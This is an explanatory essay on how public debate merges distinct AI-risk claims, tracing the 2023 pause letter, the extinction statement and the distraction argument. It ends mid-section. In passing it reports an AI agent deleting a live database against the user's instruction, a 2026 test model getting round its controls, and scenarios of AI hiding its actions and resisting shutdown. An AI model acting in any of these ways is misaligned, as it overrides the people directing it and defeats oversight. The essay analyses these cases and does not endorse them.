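# How different claims about AI risk are conflated in public debate, and what that has done to policy

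## The separate claims called AI risk, and how they get merged

"AI risk" means the harm that artificial intelligence may do. The phrase entered everyday politics after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people now use it for at least five different claims. One is that criminals and hostile states will use AI as a tool. Another is that AI systems make mistakes while people rely on them. A third is that AI is already hurting workers, children and people it has misjudged. A fourth is that humans will lose control of very capable systems, and a fifth is that AI will kill everyone. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. Yet journalists, legislators and experts often treat two of them as one, or take evidence about one as if it settled another. This conflation matters because the claims call for different laws.

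*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists earlier surveys that divide AI risks differently, either into three categories (societal harms, misuse and loss of control) or into four (malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs). It calls such categories "fairly subjective".

### Five claims

Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people who deliberately use AI to attack, defraud or deceive. The claim holds if AI gives such people help that they could not easily get elsewhere, and if neither the system's safeguards nor the target's defences stop them. Evidence includes police records and trials that measure how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous task. The evidence is strong for fraud. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) includes many cases, among them campaigns recorded by the US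 Federal Bureau of Investigation since April 2025 in which attackers use AI-generated voices to pose as senior officials. The evidence is weaker for biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. It remains hard to tell how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds attackers back. The remedies aim to stop attackers through checks on who may use the most dangerous capabilities, screening of orders for materials, policing and better-defended targets.

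The claim about unreliability is that AI systems cause harm, without any attacker, when they fail or make things up while people depend on them. It holds wherever systems fail too often for the task they are used for. The evidence includes accidents and error rates in realistic tests. In July 2025 an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause changes. The World Internet Conference reports that the coding platform running the agent responded by separating development databases from live ones. Most remedies for unreliability involve better engineering, testing before use, human checks on important steps, or liability for those who deploy a system that is not good enough.

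Present harms are those already occurring, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour abuses and harm to children. It is often clear that these harms occur, but harder to show that AI caused them. One experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students did show this. Students who practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could simply give them the answers did better while practising, but scored about 17% lower in the exam than students who had used no AI. Statistics alone are weaker evidence of cause. The Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of those jobs in industries highly exposed to AI, but it could not separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring. Courts and regulators already know the usual remedies, which include audits and anti-discrimination, privacy and labour law.

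Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can readily stop or correct them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and names three conditions for it. The system must have capabilities that could undermine control, such as long-range planning and hiding what it does. It must tend to use them that way, for instance because training gave it a goal its developers did not intend. And people must have deployed it with enough access and permissions to do damage. The report, whose evidence ends in December 2025, found early signs of these capabilities but no system in which they were advanced enough for loss of control.

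Newer evidence came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had affected real outside systems. The World Internet Conference notes that OpenAI's model got round its controls, whereas badly configured test environments let Anthropic's models out. The OpenAI case therefore bears on capability and propensity, and the Anthropic case mainly on deployment. Different conditions also call for different remedies: evaluation before release, research on alignment (making a system's goals match the intended ones), narrow permissions, and a shutdown that works.

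Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans, by whatever route. Killing everyone would take far more than a disaster. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes how he and two colleagues looked for any scenario in which AI could do it. Firing all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team could not rule out some other routes, such as a combination of engineered pathogens, or the secret manufacture of a few hundred megatons of gases much more potent than carbon dioxide. It concluded that an AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the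 ability to win human help and hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep operating without humans.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that if humans lost control permanently, the AI would have no need to hurry. It could do slowly, and with low technology, what no sudden attack would achieve. Much therefore depends on whether a loss of control would last, and nobody has direct evidence about that.

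No one can wait for direct evidence of extinction, but researchers can test the steps towards it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that evidence for one step does not establish the whole pathway. They say an argument for extinction must also show why intervention, adaptation and survival in remote places would all fail. The remedies for extinction risk include those for loss of control and anything that helps people survive. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the potent gases and better pandemic surveillance.

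These five claims are about different kinds of things. Misuse and unreliability are causes of harm, present harms are defined by when they occur, loss of control is an event, and extinction is an outcome. Fraud with a cloned voice, for example, is both misuse and a present harm, so a speaker can move from one claim to another without noticing.

### Extinction, catastrophe and the word "existential"

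Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, identify two pathways to human extinction in the literature. In the first, people use AI to cause extinction, maliciously or by accident, most plausibly with biological or chemical weapons. Part of the danger is that AI gives many more people access to expert knowledge. In 2022, for example, researchers showed that a system built to design medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. In the second pathway, an AI pursues goals that conflict with human interests and resists correction. The first pathway does not assume artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that performs well across about as wide a range of tasks as a human does, but the second usually assumes that or something beyond it.

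AI could cause extinction without any loss of control, by doing exactly what a murderous user asks, and loss of control need not end in extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss-of-control scenarios of varying severity, the worst being the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) treats loss of control as a pathway to such outcomes. The safety framework of Naver, a South Korean internet company, merges the two by defining loss of control as AI "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", in a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Under that definition, an agent that escaped its operators and disabled a hospital network for a week would not count as a loss of control.

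"Existential risk" causes more trouble than any other term. Philosophers such as Toby Ord use it to mean extinction or another permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three such outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have lost any real influence over their future. In public debate the term often means extinction alone. The mathematician Timothy Gowers explicitly adopts that narrow sense in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), and Swoboda and colleagues recommend it. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm short of extinction, and laws set their own thresholds for it in deaths or money. An attack that killed a million people would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors could rebuild.

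Few writers distinguish these terms consistently, and Swoboda and colleagues give examples from both sides of the debate. Joy Buolamwini, a critic of the focus on existential risk, moves in a 2023 book from lethal weapons to individual deaths to structural violence without noting that the subject has changed. Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. Among those who warn about existential risk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio treated "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article. "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, does not define existential risk. A World Internet Conference report that is otherwise careful about categories has a single glossary entry for "Catastrophic and Existential Risks".

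### Cause, severity, timing and probability

Even when people agree on terms, they can mean different things by calling a risk "serious". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classifies risks separately by cause and severity, because misuse, misaligned goals and the wider effects of AI on society can each do anything from injuring one person to derailing civilisation. The World Internet Conference classifies risks by urgency and potential consequences. It calls for a rapid response to frequent local harm, monitoring of wide harm that builds up slowly, and safeguards before deployment where harm is both urgent and hard to reverse.

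Many writers call present harms "near-term" and loss of control "long-term", which wrongly suggests that everyone who worries about loss of control considers it a distant problem. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) proposes dropping those labels, since many leading experts think the decisive advance in AI may come this decade.

Belief in rapid AI progress is also separate from worry about AI. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubted that language models had much to do with general intelligence, but he was still alarmed by criminals using them and by what he called "mediocre AI", which is unreliable, widely deployed, and has access to too much. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argued that general intelligence was remote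 but that building it without solving alignment would be extremely risky. Progress has since been faster than the commentary predicted, but its two views are still consistent. People can also expect rapid progress without being worried. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI would eliminate some jobs and create others, and that the transition was no cause for concern.

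Altman's remark comes from the material that Koçak, Puranam and Truong analysed in *Why They Disagree* (2026). They used language models to break the arguments of Fridman's guests into premises, then paired optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, 82% of the opposing pairs contradicted each other. About two-thirds of the root disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, and fewer concerned values or current facts. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about whether AI will advance gradually and whether people could recover from its failures. On AI companionship, only 26% of the opposing pairs contradicted each other; in the rest, one person could have held both views. One podcast's guests don't represent public debate, but the contrast suggests that clearer terms would resolve some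 disputes about AI, though not the one about extinction.

### Two experts who both say 10%

People in the AI industry often estimate the danger as a single number, "p(doom)", the probability of doom. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out that some of them mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The published figures still appear in one list: 99.99% from Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose estimate was for "a catastrophic outcome".

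In a hypothetical example, two experts each tell a legislature that AI risk is 10%, but they mean different things. Expert A means a 10% chance that by 2036 somebody uses AI in an attack that kills at least 100,000 people. She thinks one in a thousand such attacks would end in human extinction, and she sees no other route to it, so she puts the chance of extinction at 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.01%. Expert B means a 10% chance of human extinction by 2036. He gets this by multiplying a 50% chance that somebody builds a system able to escape human control, a 40% chance that it then escapes for good, and a 50% chance that extinction follows by 2036.

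A wants a law that makes sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders and makes AI companies check who uses models with biological skills. B wants developers to need a licence to train the largest models, and a regulator with the power to halt training. A's law would not reduce B's 10% risk, because none of that risk comes from human attackers, and B's law would not affect models that criminals already have. Extinction is the only question both have answered, and their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but a headline that gave "10%" for each would make them seem to agree.

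The number can also change without anyone changing their mind. If "doom" includes a permanent loss of control, B's figure is 20%. If he had meant 10% over a century, the annual risk (assumed constant) would be about 0.1% instead of 1%. Neither expert has said whether their estimate assumes that the legislature acts.

Forecasts of AI risk are sometimes repeated with the wrong deadline. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but a few lines later gave the date as 2030, some six years too early. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a better practice, taken from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, of defining an outcome, setting a deadline, and waiting to see whether the forecast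 was right. This doesn't work for extinction, so a project involving Tetlock has AI forecasters estimate the chances of disasters of increasing severity, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the most severe disaster at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Observers can at least score the forecasts of smaller disasters, though a good record on those would be only indirect support for a forecast about the largest.

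### Four kinds of conflation

The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | Two claims pass as one | A senator calls cloned voices and extinction "the AI threat" and offers one law for both |
| Substitution | One claim, or the evidence for it, takes another's place | A witness warns of an AI-assisted attack; the headline is "AI could wipe us out, says expert" |
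| Caricature | A critic attributes a stronger or sillier claim to an opponent | A researcher warns about badly specified goals; a critic replies that machines cannot hate |
| Inference from motive | A critic calls a claim false because of why someone makes it | "AI companies profit from talk of extinction, so there is no such risk" |

In March 2023, after Marcus had signed an open letter of concern and repeated a warning by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, people on Twitter began to speculate, wrongly, that he had come to believe superintelligence was imminent.

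Inference from motive is the hardest of the four to judge, because motives sometimes matter. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards talk of existential threat as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Häggström objects to such explanations, then offers his own psychological explanation for why AI ethicists dismiss existential risk, though only after several pages on the substance. A speaker's interest is a good reason to discount a claim that rests only on their word, such as a percentage based on gut feeling. It has no bearing on whether an argument that others can check is sound. The distraction argument, that attention to extinction takes attention or resources from present harms, also doesn't settle whether the risk of extinction is real, since it could be correct even if the risk is real.

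### When grouping is legitimate

Some claims belong together because they share a cause or a remedy. Skill at finding flaws in software helps a criminal break into a bank, and it would also help an AI system that resisted shutdown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts unreliability and loss of control under one heading, "malfunctions", but gives separate evidence and countermeasures for each. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a research agenda from July of that year, covers reliability, loss of control, testing and incident response in a single plan. Vermeer argues from the sceptical side that research on AI safety is worth the money even for people who doubt the risk of extinction, since the same work reduces smaller and more certain harms.

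A register of AI accidents and near misses is useful to people who worry about fraud, about faulty systems and about loss of control, and the World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had a reasonably stable arrangement for one. The evidence from a register is weaker than it looks, however. A monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counted about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more in the first eight months of 2026 than in all of 2025. But it counts media reports, so some of the rise may come from increased coverage. Evidence for one claim also shouldn't be used to support an unrelated one, since even a large number of recorded frauds is weak evidence about extinction.

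### Three questions for each case

Between 2023 and December 2026, people merged different claims about AI risk in open letters, US Senate hearings, the remits of government bodies, Californian bills and the European Union's AI Act. They also did so in the fight over preemption (a federal rule that blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject), in alliances between people with different fears, and in the public alarm of September 2026. Each case raises three questions: who merged which claims, what changed afterwards in a text (such as a definition in a bill) or an alliance (such as who signed a letter with whom), and what else could explain the change. For example, a bill that loses its clause on discrimination after a hearing full of talk about extinction may have lost it because an industry lobbied, a committee changed hands or a governor threatened a veto.

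## The open letters of 2023 and the story of two camps

In the spring of 2023, two American non-profit organisations each published a short text about the dangers of AI and invited prominent people to sign it. One listed several risks and asked for a pause in development, while the other was a single sentence about extinction. Critics answered both within days or weeks. The argument soon became known as a quarrel between "AI ethics" and "AI safety", although many of the people involved did not hold the views attributed to them.

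### Two texts

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that other AI research could go on and people could keep using systems already on the market.

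The institute based its case for the pause on four questions. Should we let machines fill our information channels with propaganda and untruth? Should we automate all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilisation? The first question concerns misuse or unreliability, the second concerns a harm that AI could do while working as intended, and the last two concern loss of control. The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the body of the letter. Besides the pause, the institute wanted new regulators, tracking of very capable systems and large computing clusters, watermarks on synthetic media, audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

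The letter's first footnote merged the claims more thoroughly than its questions did. The letter opens with the claim that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research", and the footnote lists twelve works. They include Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a forecast of the effect of language models on American jobs, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the harms of large language models. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the citations in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that citing people implied only that they endorsed the opening sentence, not the whole letter. But Bender and her co-authors did not endorse that sentence either, since they deny that language models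 have human-competitive intelligence. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work was also in the footnote, told Reuters that AI could worsen dangers such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence.

The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came on 30 May. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The leaders of the biggest AI companies had not signed the pause letter, as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) pointed out. The new statement was easier for them to sign because it did not call for them to stop anything.

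The sentence mentions extinction but not how AI might cause it. According to Bova in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, sent journalists a list of possible routes that included AI-designed bioweapons, so the risks he had in mind included misuse. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it crucial to address harms that people already feel, but its headline was "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Signatories had agreed that the two dangers deserve similar priority, which someone could believe while thinking one much less likely than the other.

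### What the critics thought was missing

DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, published a reply to the pause letter on 31 March. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms of AI to the people and companies that deploy it. Coldewey (2023), in *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, reported the harms it says the letter ignored: worker exploitation, data theft, synthetic media that reinforces existing power, and the concentration of that power in fewer hands. The statement calls for companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. It also objects to the phrase "powerful digital minds". A passage quoted in *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023) argues that such language leads people to trust chatbots too much and shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine.

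The two sides overlapped on remedies. In Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four researchers whose work the letter cited say they agree with several of its recommendations and had proposed watermarking themselves in 2021. They did not sign, because they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations. They are largely right about what the letter omits. It mentions propaganda, jobs and liability, but not discrimination, underpaid data workers or the use of artists' work without consent.

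Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went through the letter's questions one at a time in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. For each question, they named a speculative danger that the letter raised and a real one that it neglected.

| Subject of the letter's question | Speculative, according to Narayanan and Kapoor | Real, according to Narayanan and Kapoor |
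|---|---|---|
| Propaganda and untruth | Floods of deliberate disinformation | People trusting false output: the news site CNET found errors in 41 of 77 articles it had drafted with an automated tool |
| Jobs | AI makes all jobs obsolete | Companies take artists' work without paying, hire content filterers for under $2 an hour, and gain power over workers |
| Nonhuman minds and loss of control | Long-term existential risk | Chatbots leak confidential data, and attackers hijack AI assistants |

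Their pairs join different risks. The first row replaces misuse with unreliability, and the third replaces loss of control with attacks by people. Evidence for the risks in the right-hand column is therefore little reason to dismiss those in the middle one. They argued separately against the first two speculative dangers, saying that disinformation is harder to spread than to write and that a model's exam results reveal little about how well it would do a job. They offered no comparable argument against loss of control, only the observation that science fiction has primed people to expect it. The label "speculative" also fits less well since the OpenAI and Anthropic test incidents of summer 2026, which were real, though far from extinction.

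Narayanan and Kapoor had a stronger case against the pause itself. A pause does nothing about models already in use, and they expected most new risks to come from the thousands of applications that companies were building on those models. They also thought the models were too cheap and too widely understood for anyone to contain. They preferred to regulate AI through product safety and consumer protection. Someone who expects the worst harm from a few very large future models has reason to prefer limits on training, so the choice of remedy depends partly on where people expect the harm to come from.

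Techdirt reports that Narayanan called the letter's questions "nonsense" and "ridiculous", but it also quotes a tweet in which he called the long-term concerns valid and complained that people had used them to divert attention from present harms. Researchers have since tested this distraction argument.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* in reply to the extinction statement on the day it came out. They took "risk of extinction from AI" to imply an autonomous rogue system, and objected that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do the same damage much sooner. Hendrycks would have agreed about the rogue human, since his own list of risks included bioweapons. They also disputed the urgency, arguing that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them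 should shut down their data centres at once. Since the signatories evidently did not believe this, they argued, harms already under way should come first.

Brauner and Chan (2023), who had volunteered to help write the statement and collect signatures, answered in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They wrote that many researchers expected AI to surpass people within about twenty years, which left little time to build international institutions. They also argued that present and future harms share causes. One is that developers can't make systems behave exactly as intended. For example, a health-care algorithm meant to allocate care by need used past spending as a proxy, so it discriminated against Black patients, on whom hospitals had spent less. Another shared cause is competition, which rewards companies for skipping safety checks. Shared causes are a good argument for shared remedies such as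 independent audits, but they don't show that extinction is likely. Brauner and Chan also accept that present and future harms sometimes require different work.

### Gary Marcus, a misread signatory

Gary Marcus signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement. His immediate worry was "mediocre AI", not superintelligence. Like Yann LeCun, who dismisses most talk of AI doom, he called language models an "off-ramp" on the road to general intelligence. He argued that power mattered more than intelligence, since a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. As an example of software being given too much access, he cited a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software tool.

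Before publication, a colleague asked Marcus whether the letter would create unjustified fears of imminent superintelligence. The question was reasonable, because Marcus had signed a text that calls AI systems "human-competitive at general tasks" and speaks of digital minds, and a list of signatories doesn't show their reservations. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng treated the attention that the pause proposal received as a success for "AI doomsayers", a description that would cover Marcus and everyone else who supported the proposal.

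By June reporters were placing Marcus in the opposite camp. AFP interviewed him, set him "against AI's apocalyptic doomsayers" and reported that he thought existential threats "may currently be 'overblown'". The Star ran the interview as *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023), dropping both "may" and "currently" from the headline. In the longer version in the Taipei Times, Marcus says that he is not that concerned about extinction "at least for now", because the scenarios are not concrete. He also worries about systems that people do not control very well, about elections, and about an AI-driven market panic that one country blames on another and that ends in nuclear war. This fits what he wrote in March, when he insisted that the choice between present and future risks was "not an either/or".

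Gary Marcus's position had changed little by December 2025. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, he reuses an image from his 2023 essay to say that language models are not general intelligence but give people a chance to prepare for it. He adds that nobody can really align them, because they break instructions such as "don't hallucinate". He also doubted that they would ever bring the revolution their developers had promised. The progress of 2026 counts heavily against that forecast, but his worry about unreliable systems with too much access never depended on it.

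### From several disagreements to two camps

The critics of the letters disagreed with the signatories about at least four things: whether language models are anything like minds, how likely a loss of control is, who is to blame for harm, and which laws would help. News reports often reduced these to a single disagreement. Coldewey's headline described "ethicists" firing back, and Reuters summarised the critics as contrasting "imagined apocalyptic scenarios" with immediate concerns such as racist or sexist bias.

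Some journalists did not accept the division into two camps. Semafor warned readers not to lump together worries about killer robots, jobs, bias, privacy and national security. *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (Meyer, 2023) identified at least three extremes. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, and the investor Marc Andreessen both rejected the fear of extinction. Whittaker saw it as a diversion from surveillance and exploitation by large technology companies, while Andreessen wanted everyone to build AI as fast as possible. Someone's doubt about extinction risk is therefore a poor guide to which laws they want.

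Dividing the debate into more than two camps did not always describe it more accurately. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, published on Schneier on Security by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, divides the debate into doomsayers, reformers, and warriors who speak of national security and competition with China. It describes the doomsayers as fearing an AI "capable of wiping out all life on Earth". The extinction statement, which Schneier himself had signed, does not go that far. Dori-Hacohen also signed it, two months after objecting to the use of her work in the pause letter, so neither she nor Schneier fits the story that one camp fears extinction and the other studies real harms.

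### The stereotypes and what lies behind them

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) gives the fullest account of the story of two camps. It capitalizes "Ethics" and "Alignment" to mark them as stereotypes. The stereotypical Ethics camp cares about discrimination, inequality and the mistreatment of workers, and traces these to prejudice in society. It thinks the excitement about AI is unjustified and holds developers responsible for what they build. The stereotypical Alignment camp worries that a powerful AI with the wrong goals will cause extinction, and treats this as a technical problem. It thinks the excitement is justified and that competition between companies and countries partly determines the future.

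The deepest real difference between the two camps, in their account, is arguably over how likely AI is to escape human control. People associated with Alignment generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while people associated with Ethics consider this negligible or impossible for the foreseeable future. This disagreement leads to disputes about urgency, money and even good faith, because a warning looks like a sales pitch to people who think the danger is impossible. The two camps also differ in their values. Alignment researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, whereas Ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens, so two people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about what to do first. The two groups also grew out of different academic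 fields and in many cases have hardly dealt with each other.

Both camps nevertheless blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, think that technology companies seldom take responsibility seriously, and support many of the same policies. Bristow and colleagues add that many people belong to neither camp, including security professionals, open-source developers, libertarians, and supporters of "e/acc", a movement that wants to speed up AI development. People also disagree on other questions, such as whether AI companies' power is undemocratic and whether openly released models are dangerous.

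Their remarks on vocabulary explain some of the misunderstandings. Reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a wrongful arrest caused by a faulty algorithm is not a safety matter for the person arrested. One group uses "existential risk" to mean human extinction, while the other also applies it to threats to particular people or communities. When Joy Buolamwini moves from lethal weapons to structural violence, this may therefore reflect the wider usage more than carelessness.

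The paper is a map of opinions, not a survey, so it cannot show how many people match either stereotype. It suggests that only a minority object to bridging the divide, but gives no count. It also withholds some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check who made several of the harshest remarks.

### The TESCREAL charge

Some critics of the pause letter also objected to the beliefs of the people behind it. Gebru and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors linked the Future of Life Institute to longtermism, which gives people in the far future the same moral weight as people alive now, and to a vision of enhanced posthumans who colonise space. The letter mentions neither posthumans nor space. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later grouped transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL. Transhumanists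 want to enhance people with technology, and effective altruists try to do the most good they can with limited resources.

The charge is that these overlapping movements produced both the ambition to build general intelligence and the fear of it, and that their roots in eugenics discredit the whole agenda. Torres put it briefly in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, saying that longtermists promoted general intelligence as humanity's saviour, billionaires believed them, companies began to build it, and then the same people panicked at how fast it was moving.

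Some evidence supports the social connection. Semafor reported that Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and that another wealthy technologist, Jaan Tallinn, co-founded it. Tegmark responded to suspicions about Musk's motives by saying that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. But rejecting the letter because of these ties would mean judging it by its backers' motives, and the funding is weak evidence about signatories such as Marcus, whose reasons had nothing to do with digital people.

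Opponents of the charge, including some outside the Alignment community, reply that it conflates distinct ideas. A person can want to prevent an AI catastrophe without wanting to colonise space or enhance the species, and preventing one would be worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. Bristow and colleagues note that even the critics who use the acronym are unsure how many AI developers hold these views. They suggest separating the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it. Someone could then reject the belief that humanity's destiny lies in general intelligence and still want to test whether a system obeys a shutdown command.

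### What followed in policy

The six months ended without a pause. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* had observed at the time of the extinction statement that nobody had implemented one. Apart from the dispute over risks, the proposal had practical weaknesses. The leaders of the companies that would have had to stop had not signed the letter, and Mitchell pointed out that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4".

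Some of the letter's other proposals, including watermarks and the tracking of very large training runs, did appear in later laws and government orders. This is weak evidence that the letter influenced them, because the institute's critics had proposed watermarking two years earlier and governments were hearing similar advice from many other sources.

The extinction statement proposed no law. Its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope that it would make the subject respectable to discuss in politics. But as Lazar and colleagues wrote on the day of its release, 10 Downing Street had already invoked the risk of extinction and a White House strategy document had mentioned it. Earlier that month, Marcus and Sam Altman had both told a US Senate hearing that they wanted an agency to govern AI. The statement did not start what governments did later in 2023, though it may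 have sped it up.

Its effect on alliances is easier to document, at least for the pause letter. Four researchers who agreed with several of the letter's recommendations publicly opposed it because of the claims that accompanied them. The Future of Life Institute has since looked for wider support, and in March 2026 it presented its Pro-Human AI Declaration as the demand of "a broad coalition" worried about lost jobs and concentrated power.

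## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms spread well beyond the critics of the two letters. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial. A committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the committee's warning, also complains on behalf of poorer countries that the rich world's fear of extinction draws investment into the digital economy and leaves actual suffering elsewhere unnoticed. These are claims about cause and effect, so evidence can count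 for or against them.

### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt the distraction argument from articles, blog posts and interviews. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
2. Technology executives dominate discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation.
3. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
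4. Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on AI that may exist one day.

Another premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so Swoboda and colleagues examine whether the premises are true. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms.

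Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for this growth than talk of extinction, since it both attracted investors and alarmed people who worry about existential risk. More money for AI could also pay for work on present harms.

Executives are prominent too, but Swoboda and colleagues attribute this to the executives' existing power. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their own industries, usually by playing down the dangers. This comparison explains why politicians listen to AI executives, but not why some of those executives talk about extinction instead of playing down the danger. Swoboda and colleagues accept that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but they see such lobbying as normal commercial behaviour.

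Swoboda and colleagues offer thin evidence about how companies frame risk. One example is that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. The other is a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company's agreements stopped employees from warning regulators. They infer from this complaint that OpenAI prefers to suppress discussion of every kind of harm, but a company could do that and still talk about the distant future in public. Their better argument is that frightening people about extinction would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened people ask for more regulation.

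They point out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic harm, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. So politicians could still address present harms while others talked about extinction.

They conclude that the argument's claims are "largely unsupported", which is weaker than calling them false. They accept that some distraction is possible, since removing bias from training data may do nothing about existential risk and a laboratory with a fixed budget might have to choose between the two. Against the argument, they cite steady or growing interest in AI ethics in Google searches and continued funding for ethics organisations, but that evidence dates from 2023, too early to show a slow shift in priorities. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published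 the pause letter and has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Readers can check the reasoning themselves, but this tie is a reason to examine the choice of examples closely.

### Finite attention

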